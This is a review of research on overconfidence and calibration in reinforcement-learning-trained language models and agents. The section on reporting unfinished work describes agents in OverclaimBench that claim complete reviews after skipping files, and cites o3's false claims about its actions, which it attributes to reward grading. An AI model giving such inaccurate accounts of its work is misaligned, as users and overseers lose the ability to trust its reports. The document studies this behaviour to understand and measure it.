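Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, compared small and large models on tasks in a computer terminal. The models included Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, which is Qwen3.5-9B after further reinforcement learning. Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Tmax*, trained Tmax-9B on about 13,500 generated terminal tasks, rewarding only outcomes and using no supervised fine-tuning first.

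Suvarna and colleagues showed each model only the task description and asked for its probability of success. They averaged five estimates per task and compared the average with the results of repeated attempts. Each prediction in the table is the reported success rate plus the reported overconfidence.

| Model and benchmark | Success | Overconfidence | Average prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
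| Qwen3.5-9B, TBLite | 42.0% | 38 points | 80% |
| Tmax-9B, TBLite | 55.1% | 22 points | 77% |
| GLM-5.2, TBLite | 72.8% | 13 points | 86% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 21.6% | 41 points | 63% |
| Tmax-9B, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 31.5% | 24 points | 56% |
| GLM-5.2, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 62.3% | 15 points | 77% |

All three models were overconfident on both benchmarks. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B and the much larger GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

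Outcome training cut overconfidence by 16 points on TBLite and 17 on Terminal-Bench. More than half of the improvement came from the higher success rate, but the predicted success rates also fell, by about 3 and 7 points. In the single-answer experiments, by contrast, stated confidence usually rose. However, this comparison covers only one pair of models, and training may affect a prediction made before any work differently from confidence in a finished answer.

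The training made Tmax-9B 13 points better at doing TBLite tasks but only about 1 point better at judging attempts at them. Suvarna and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B, Tmax-9B and GLM-5.2 each choose the best of 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each task. A random choice would have succeeded 42.0% of the time. Qwen3.5-9B's choices succeeded 54.2% of the time, Tmax-9B's 55.4% and GLM-5.2's 64.6%.

### Search tools and code tools

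The most direct evidence on reinforcement learning comes from Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*. They tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in three settings: answering directly, using a tool when prompted to, and using the tool after reinforcement learning. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a Python interpreter for maths.

Their measure is mean confidence on incorrect predictions (MCIP):

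$$\text{MCIP} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D} \hat p_i$$

Here D is the set of questions the model got wrong in every setting, and p̂ᵢ is its stated confidence in its answer to question i. Using the same questions in all three settings keeps the set of errors from changing with accuracy.

| Test | Accuracy: direct / prompted tool / RL-trained | MCIP: direct / prompted tool / RL-trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
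| Natural Questions (search) | 15.5% / 34.3% / 43.1% | 87.9% / 90.1% / 94.8% |
| HotpotQA (search) | 18.7% / 22.4% / 27.4% | 85.9% / 91.1% / 96.7% |
| AIME 2024 (code) | 12.2% / 4.4% / 18.2% | 96.8% / 91.5% / 86.8% |
| AIME 2025 (code) | 15.7% / 5.8% / 19.8% | 96.8% / 90.4% / 87.9% |
| MATH-500 (code) | 63.4% / 48.6% / 77.0% | 97.1% / 91.3% / 89.0% |

Using search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while using code made it less confident in them. Reinforcement learning raised this confidence by a further 5 points or so with search and lowered it by a further 2 to 5 points with code. The differences between direct answering and the RL-trained agents were statistically significant. Both kinds of training rewarded correct answers, so this reward alone doesn't determine whether confidence rises or falls.

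MCIP leaves out the questions that the agent learned to answer correctly, so a rise in it doesn't mean that overall overconfidence grew. On Natural Questions, the RL-trained agent's ECE was 0.528, so its overconfidence was at most 53 points. If the prompted agent was at least 90% confident on average, as it was on the shared errors, its overconfidence was at least 56 points. Overall overconfidence therefore probably fell, even though the remaining errors became harder to spot.

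Xuan and colleagues attribute the contrast to the feedback from each tool. A Python interpreter returns an error message when code is broken, whereas a search engine nearly always returns some text, whether or not it answers the question. The agent may then treat having searched as evidence that its answer is right.

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of being right, and its code runs without errors for 95% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones. After a run without errors, the chance of being right is 0.475/(0.475 + 0.20), or 70%. After an error, it is 0.025/(0.025 + 0.30), or 8%. If a search returns plausible text equally often for right and wrong answers, the chance stays at 50%, so any increase in confidence is unjustified.

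Consistent with this account, the RL-trained agent's confidence seems to have depended little on how good its evidence was. The search engine in the main experiments covered only a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. With it, the agent had an accuracy of 34.8% and an ECE of 0.61 on a set of checked SimpleQA questions. With a commercial web search service, its accuracy rose to 76.2% and its ECE fell to about 0.21. Its mean confidence was at most 96% to 97% in both cases.

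The experiment doesn't prove that feedback is the cause, because the subject and the training recipe changed along with the tool. All search questions were factual and all code questions mathematical. A stronger test would use the same maths problems and compare confidence after code runs without errors with confidence after it fails. Xuan and colleagues also used only one three-billion-parameter model for this comparison.

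### Answering without enough evidence

Search agents can also be overconfident, answering even when their searches have failed. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to search, first on 5,000 example searches by a stronger model and then by reinforcement learning with a binary correctness reward. The trained agent answered 54.4% of test questions correctly and refused only 0.2%, so it answered nearly all the others incorrectly.

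Making 30% of the training questions unanswerable and rewarding refusals on them raised the refusal rate only to 1.8%. When the agent was not first trained on example searches, the same mixture raised the rate to 52%, and accuracy fell from 47% to 31%. The agent trained on examples probably changed so little because it almost never refused, which left few refusals to reward, as with Song and colleagues' smallest maths model.

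*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes a related pattern in agents whose stored information may be out of date. After a failure, such an agent must either persist or switch to something else. Training on outcomes made agents switch more when switching helped and less when it didn't. But when switching was rare in the text the model had learned from, reinforcement learning made it even rarer. If this account is right, outcome training makes an agent persist too long mainly when few of its training attempts succeed by switching.

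Outcome training doesn't always lead to more answers on poor evidence. In *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with four RL-trained search agents on seven question sets. They counted an answer as overconfident if the agent had never found evidence that was both clear and sufficient. The overconfidence rate was 63.1% for the original model and 35.3% for the trained agents.

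Better searching could explain much of that drop, since an agent that finds good evidence more often has fewer chances to answer without it. The share of cases where an agent had good evidence but gave no answer rose from 3.0% to 8.5%. A combined measure of both mistakes improved only from 0.329 to 0.309, so there is only weak evidence that training taught the agents when to answer.

### Reporting unfinished work as finished

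An agent's closing report is another form of behavioural confidence, because it indicates to the user whether the work still needs checking. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) introduced OverclaimBench to compare these reports with what agents did. In each of its five tasks, an agent reviews a collection of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service or to check mathematical proofs. All the files fit in each model's context window, and the prompts ask the agent to describe the scope of its review.

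The researchers counted a file as read if any line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool output. Another language model then classified the reports from incomplete reviews. Twelve models did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three tasks. The table gives results for six models and for all twelve.

| Model | Runs that missed at least one file | Of those: claimed a complete review | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted it |
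| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| All twelve models | 68% | 53% | 28% | 20% |

About 80% of the incomplete reviews were therefore misleading. The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of these defects, compared with 32% for runs that opened every file. Runs that disclosed that the review was incomplete missed even more (77%), but their users had been warned.

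In a separate experiment with six models, the agents had to delegate part of the work to other agents. More of the runs then covered every file, but 83% to 100% of the remaining incomplete reviews were misleading, depending on the model.

These rates apply to demanding reviews, since simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. Smyth and colleagues developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus. The benchmark can't distinguish an agent that has lost track of its work from one that misreports it. Only the first is overconfidence in the strict sense, although both mislead the user.

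### One reward for a long series of actions

Confidence in a long task is harder to get right than confidence in a single answer. If a task has 20 steps, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, and any error makes the task fail, the chance of success is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. An agent that accurately gave each step a 95% chance would still be badly overconfident if it gave the whole task the same chance.

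An outcome reward does little to teach an agent to judge its progress during a run, because it scores the whole run with one number. When GRPO reinforces a successful coding run, it also reinforces any unfounded claim in that run that a function works. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, found that a shopping agent trained on recorded actions, with no reward for confidence, made step-by-step predictions of success that were near chance (AUROC 0.56). Rewards that scored the agent's confidence raised the AUROC above 0.8.

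An agent's doubts during a task, unlike a confidence number stated after an answer, can change what happens next. If a doubt leads the agent to run a test and fix a mistake, the run is more likely to succeed and training reinforces the doubt. If it only leads to another unhelpful search that uses up the available steps, training discourages the doubt. This may be another reason why confidence fell in the code agents and rose in the search agents.

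An agent writes its closing report after the work is done, so the report can't affect the result. If the reward depends only on whether the code passes its tests, an honest report and a false one earn the same reward. Failed attempts may not teach the agent to admit failure either. In the training of Tmax-9B, every attempt failed on roughly 40% of tasks, and the algorithm discards the group of attempts at a task when all of them fail.

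If a person or a language model grades the report without checking what the agent did, a convincing claim of completion can score higher than an honest account of unfinished work. Smyth and colleagues suggest that this kind of training rewards apparent completion. If so, the cause of the overconfidence would be closer to the bias towards assurance in preference feedback than to a binary reward from a reliable checker. They also suggest that agents may always have finished the work they reported in training, and so never learned to distinguish finishing a task from claiming to have finished it.

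Both explanations are hypotheses that Smyth and colleagues didn't test. They support the first by citing OpenAI's explanation that its o3 model made false claims about its actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 94% of their incomplete reviews, but the benchmark didn't include o3, so the results don't establish whether the remedy helped. Researchers could test the first hypothesis directly by training two copies of an agent on the same tasks, with one grader given only the closing report and the other also given the record of the agent's actions.

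## What changes when the reward also scores confidence

Several groups have trained models with a reward that scores confidence as well as correctness, and overconfidence usually falls a lot. This fits the hypothesis that binary correctness rewards cause overconfidence, but doesn't prove it on its own, because a penalty for misstated confidence would correct overconfidence from any source. Experiments that change only the shape of the reward are better evidence about causes.

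### Correctness minus squared error

Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, answers, analyses its uncertainty and then states a confidence q between 0 and 1. If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y-(q-y)^2$$

With 90% confidence, a correct answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one earns −0.81. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

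$$p-\bigl[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\bigr]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only when q = p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. It then earns p² on average. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

Replacing the squared error with the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, breaks this agreement. When the stated confidence equals p, the expected reward becomes p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

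| Chance of being right | Expected reward with the Brier score | With the log score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 25% | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |

Under the log score, a model with a 50% chance of being right gets an average reward of -0.19 if it answers and states its confidence honestly. It could get 0 by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence. Trying to answer gives a higher average reward only when the model's chance of being right is above about 65%.

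Damani and colleagues prove the general condition that, at every honest confidence p, the penalty after a correct answer minus the penalty after a wrong one must not exceed the reward for correctness. For the Brier score, this difference is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1. For the log score, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0.

In one guessing game, a model saw up to five random draws and had to predict the next one. When trained with the log score, it almost always gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence, so it was perfectly calibrated but got no answers right. But a 7B model trained on HotpotQA with the log score still answered 59.5% of questions correctly.

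Tan and colleagues did find the problem on ordinary datasets, using the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The table gives accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed and on the easier part of DeepMath-103K, a maths dataset.

| Reward for correctness plus | HotpotQA: easy / medium / hard | DeepMath, easy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 63% / 43% / 21% | 53% |
| Brier score | 63% / 42% / 20% | 51% |
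| Brier score, doubled | 53% / 23% / 10% | 0% |
| Log score | 20% / 6% / 2% | 0% |
| Log score, multiplied by 0.19 | 63% / 42% / 21% | 53% |

Doubling the Brier score violates the condition, because giving up then earns more reward whenever the chance of being right is below 50%. Scaling down the log score restores the condition whenever that chance is above 1 in 203, and accuracy recovered. Training on either score alone, without rewarding correctness, reduced accuracy to practically zero.

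### Results of RLCR

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLCR on HotpotQA and, separately, on maths. The table compares these models with ones trained on the same questions for correctness alone.

| Training | Trained task: accuracy / ECE / AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy / ECE / AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% / 0.37 / 0.50 | 53.9% / 0.46 / 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% / 0.03 / 0.69 | 56.2% / 0.21 / 0.68 |
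| Maths, correctness only | 72.9% / 0.26 / 0.47 | 52.5% / 0.49 / 0.52 |
| Maths, RLCR | 72.7% / 0.10 / 0.67 | 50.9% / 0.25 / 0.60 |
| Maths, SFT and then RLCR | 72.2% / 0.08 / 0.78 | 43.8% / 0.18 / 0.66 |

RLCR removed nearly all of the calibration error on HotpotQA and about half on unfamiliar datasets, where an average gap of 21 points remained. The effect also varied by model. After RLCR training on HotpotQA, OLMo-2-7B had an ECE of 0.09 on that task, compared with 0.38 after training for correctness alone. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 0.23 and 0.36.

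RLCR changes the prompt as well as the reward, and only its models are trained to analyse their uncertainty. To separate the effects of the prompt and the reward, the researchers gave RLCR's long prompt to the HotpotQA model trained only for correctness, and its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose to 0.09. The reward therefore accounts for most of the improvement.

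Finlay and colleagues make a cleaner comparison, because their correctness-only and RLCR models had both already learned to state a confidence. After RLCR, ECE on maths was 0.092 for the 7B model and 0.029 for the 30B model, compared with 0.211 and 0.162 after correctness-only training. RLCR also helped on trivia, but on SimpleQA, where both sizes got about 5% right, ECE was still 0.55 and 0.44.

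Their own method, CALIBER, has the model state its confidence twice, before and after reasoning. It scores the first against the share of attempts at the question that succeed, and the second against whether that particular answer is correct. This cut the 7B model's ECE on SimpleQA to 0.30. Swapping the two targets made ECE worse on all three unfamiliar datasets at both model sizes, so the benefit doesn't come merely from stating two numbers.

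In another experiment, Damani and colleagues took the finished correctness-only model and applied a Brier reward only to the analysis and confidence tokens. ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.08 and accuracy stayed at 62%, but AUROC reached only 0.53, so the model had mostly learned its average accuracy, not which of its answers were wrong. In a separate experiment, they rewarded an abstention with 0.5, halfway between the rewards for a wrong and a correct answer. When they later told this model never to abstain and asked for its confidence, its ECE was 0.31. Training the model to abstain therefore did little to calibrate its stated confidence.

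The last row of the table includes a short SFT stage on 500 maths examples, for which DeepSeek-R1 wrote the analyses of uncertainty. This gave the best calibration but lowered accuracy on other subjects by 7 points. Most of this loss came from a formatting habit, although the researchers first suspected that the model had forgotten knowledge. They read its outputs and found that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put an arbitrary number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt that warned against such numbers raised accuracy to 49.8%.

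### The dispute over accuracy

MIT EECS's own article on RLCR, *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, describes it as a fix that works "without giving up any accuracy". That is nearly right for the trained tasks, where accuracy fell by 0.9 and 0.2 points. Ma and colleagues disagree, arguing that optimizing for accuracy and for calibration moves the model's parameters in opposite directions, and they report larger losses.

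Their proof gives each solution a fixed confidence φ. R is 1 if the solution is correct and 0 otherwise, and the model's confidence c in a question is the average of φ over its solutions. If ℓ is the calibration loss, the overlap between the step that raises accuracy and the step that improves calibration is

$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\text{Cov}(R,\phi)$$

The proof assumes that the model is overconfident, so the loss grows with c, and that correct solutions to a question tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, so the covariance is positive. Under these assumptions, the overlap is negative, and a step towards higher accuracy also worsens calibration.

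The derivation also treats the model's accuracy as fixed, although the training step changes it. Suppose half of the solutions to a question are right, with 90% confidence, and half are wrong, with 80% confidence. Mean confidence is 85%, which is 35 points too high. If training moves 10 points of probability from the wrong solutions to the right ones, mean confidence rises to 86%. In the proof, this increase counts as harm. But accuracy rises to 60%, so the model's overconfidence falls to 26 points. Moving probability this way always raises accuracy by at least as much as confidence, so it can't increase overconfidence.

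The result also doesn't contradict the proof for RLCR, which is about the best possible policy rather than a single step. A model that writes its confidence as a number can lower that number without changing its answer.

RLCR more likely loses accuracy because it gives one advantage to the whole response. Suppose four solutions are all correct, three with 90% confidence and one with 20%. The first three each earn a reward of 0.99, and the last earns 0.36. The average is 0.83, so the last solution gets a negative advantage, and the update discourages its sound reasoning as well as its underconfidence.

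Ma and colleagues avoid this in DCPO by training the two parts of the response separately. The reasoning and answer tokens get an advantage based on correctness alone, and the confidence tokens get one based on how far the stated confidence is from a target. The target is halfway between the group's accuracy and the solution's correctness. In the divisor example, where three of eight solutions are right, the target is 69% for a right solution and 19% for a wrong one.

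The table shows their averages for Qwen3-8B over five maths benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO, asked for a confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| GRPO, asked only for an answer | 60.4% | – |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO with one shared advantage | 57.3% | 0.258 |

DCPO was almost exactly as well calibrated as RLCR but more accurate. RLCR's accuracy was 3.9 points below GRPO's when the GRPO model wasn't asked for its confidence, but only 0.9 points below when that model had to state its confidence, which it hadn't been trained to do. In the second comparison, RLCR was more accurate on three of the five benchmarks and less accurate only on the two small AIME exams. But it scored below GRPO on all three programming benchmarks, and on every maths benchmark with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B. There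 is therefore good evidence that RLCR loses some accuracy in this setup.

Separate training may not be necessary. Finlay and colleagues gave each response a single advantage, and RLCR stayed within 1 point of correctness-only training on maths at both model sizes. The studies may differ in whether GRPO divides by the standard deviation of rewards. Finlay's and Damani's groups dropped this step, but Ma and colleagues include it in their description of GRPO. If Ma's group kept it for RLCR, the bias that Bereket and Leskovec found could explain why the stated confidences of Ma's RLCR model clustered at the extremes.

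Finlay and colleagues did find one large loss. On GPQA, the 30B model got 42.8% right after RLCR and 59.9% after correctness-only training. With the other methods that scored confidence, it got between 55.7% and 61.4%, so scoring confidence doesn't always cause such a loss. The graders looked for the letter of the right option, so a formatting habit like the one in the SFT experiment may have lowered the RLCR score, but nobody has checked.

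DCPO has a theoretical weakness. Tan and colleagues point out that its confidence reward, the negative absolute error, isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose 60% of a model's solutions to a question are right and it can't tell which. DCPO's confidence targets are then 80% for the right solutions and 30% for the wrong ones. The model minimizes its average absolute error by always reporting the more common target, 80%, which is 20 points above its actual accuracy. DCPO's low ECE in practice may mean that such errors partly cancel across questions, or that training stops before the model reaches them.

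### Changing only the shape of the reward

RLCR adds a new output as well as a new reward. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, removed that complication by scoring the probabilities that the model gives to the answer options after a short piece of reasoning. If u is the list of those probabilities and u_y is the one for the correct answer, the two rewards they compared are

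$$J_{\text{Brier}}=2u_y-\sum_k u_k^2,\qquad J_{\text{linear}}=2u_y-1$$

The linear score equals the average reward for drawing an answer from the model's probabilities and getting +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. It is therefore a correctness reward without the noise of sampling. Suppose there are two options, and the evidence gives the first a 70% chance of being correct. The linear score averages 0.16 if the model gives that option 70% and 0.40 if it gives it 100%. The Brier version averages 0.58 and 0.40 for the same two choices, so it favours the 70% that matches the evidence.

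They trained Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B with each score, using the same starting models, questions and number of updates. The two tasks were answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro and judging whether a proposed answer to a school maths problem was right. Models trained with the linear score moved towards certainty, as GRPO models did. On MMLU-Pro, GRPO models gave 61% to 69% of their wrong answers a probability of at least 99%, compared with about 1% or fewer for models trained with the Brier score. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the linear and Brier models in any of the four combinations of model and task, but in three of them the Brier models were better at ranking wrong answers below right ones by confidence.

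This experiment is the most direct evidence that a reward proportional to the probability of the right answer pushes token probabilities to extremes. It also qualifies the finding by Yaldiz and colleagues that the answer token is nearly certain once the reasoning is complete, since a different reward made it much less certain. However, the 1.7B model became nearly certain on the maths task even with the Brier score. The experiment didn't directly test stated confidence, and it trained the answer probabilities without reinforcing the reasoning.

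Gao and colleagues also found that if each model declined its least confident answers until at most 20% of the rest were wrong, the Brier-trained models would answer 12 to 38 percentage points more of the MMLU-Pro questions than the GRPO models. But on the maths task, the 0.6B model was 2.7 points less accurate with Brier training than with GRPO, even though its confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones.

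Tan and colleagues varied the formula that rewards stated confidence. Under all their formulas, a model earns the highest expected reward by stating its true chance of being right, but some penalize overstating that chance more than understating it, and others do the reverse. The next table applies their formulas to an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

| Reward | Average loss from stating 80% | From stating 40% |
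| --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| Correctness plus Brier score | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.065 | 0.043 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.077 | 0.038 |

In the three small models they trained, overconfidence generally fell from the top of this list to the bottom, as predicted. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many badly formatted answers interfered with the measurement.

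The penalty for overstatement also gets stronger down the list, so the direction of the bias may not be the whole reason. A model that starts out overconfident would improve under a stronger penalty even if the penalty were symmetrical. To separate the effect of direction from the effect of strength, researchers would need to rescale the rewards so that their penalties were equally strong on average. Either way, the experiment shows that the amount of overconfidence left after training depends on the confidence reward.

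A reward with the right optimum can still train a model badly. On DeepMath's easier problems, Qwen2.5-3B reached 33% accuracy with the Brier-log hybrid reward, compared with 53% when only correctness was rewarded, although in theory the hybrid gives the model no incentive to answer wrongly.

### Agents and forecasters

Hathidara extended the idea to agents by asking the model to state its confidence at every step and scoring it against the outcome of the whole attempt. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. Each update combined the usual reward for success with one of four Brier-based confidence rewards, and a control run rewarded only the format of the confidence.

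| Training | Tasks solved | ECE, all steps | AUROC, first three steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20% | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Success and format only | 19% | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Success, format and confidence | 19–20% | 0.05–0.12 | 0.74–0.79 |

The control run isolates the effect of the confidence reward because the agents' training was otherwise the same. Much of the fall in ECE came from the agents learning how rarely they succeed. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and mean confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. The rise in AUROC is better evidence of judgment, but it came mainly from recognizing which tasks were too hard. The agents didn't get measurably better at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task, but in TextWorld, another text game, they improved at this in the first few steps.

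Two of the ALFWorld rewards left an ECE of about 0.11, possibly because of their design. One of them added a bonus of 0.4c(1 − c), where c is the stated confidence, to keep confidence away from 0% and 100%. This bonus makes the reward improper, meaning that reporting the true chance of success doesn't always earn the most on average. If the true chance is 5.7%, the best report is about 18%, and the agent's remaining error is close to that difference.

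The log score is safer for forecasting than for answering questions, because a forecaster can't make sure of the outcome the way a model can by deliberately answering wrong. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained GPT-OSS-120B on about 7,000 yes-or-no questions about news events. They compared five strictly proper scoring rules and kept everything else the same. None of the runs divided by the standard deviation. The table shows the results on 965 new questions. Of the two Beta rules, Beta(2,8) puts most of its weight on low probabilities and Beta(8,8) on those near 50%.

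| Reward | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

Four of the rules roughly halved the calibration error, but Beta(8,8) barely changed it. Only 28.5% of the events happened, so most good forecasts lie well below 50%, where Beta(8,8) hardly penalizes an error. The smaller differences are less reliable because the researchers ran training only once for most rewards. When they repeated the log and Brier runs with three random seeds, small differences in overall performance varied with the seed.

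### Which causes the experiments isolate

In the linear-score control, which kept the data and model the same, removing one term from the reward was enough to make the model assign near-certain token probabilities to wrong answers.

With the same starting checkpoint and output format, models stayed overconfident when the reward ignored their stated confidence and became much better calibrated when the reward scored it. The lack of a penalty for overconfidence therefore explains why it survives training, but not where it came from. Qwen2.5-7B was already badly overconfident before any of this training, although MIT EECS credits the researchers with tracing the problem to the correctness reward. The experiments also don't show why stated confidence rises under a reward that ignores it. For example, training might remove expressions of doubt from the reasoning, and a confidence reward could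 counteract that effect without identifying it as the cause.

RLCR doesn't test the explanation that guessing earns more reward than abstaining, because that is still true under RLCR. A model with a 10% chance of being right earns an average reward of 0.01 if it guesses and states 10% confidence, and 0 if it writes "I don't know" with 0% confidence. The best policy is to keep guessing and state an accurate confidence for each guess.
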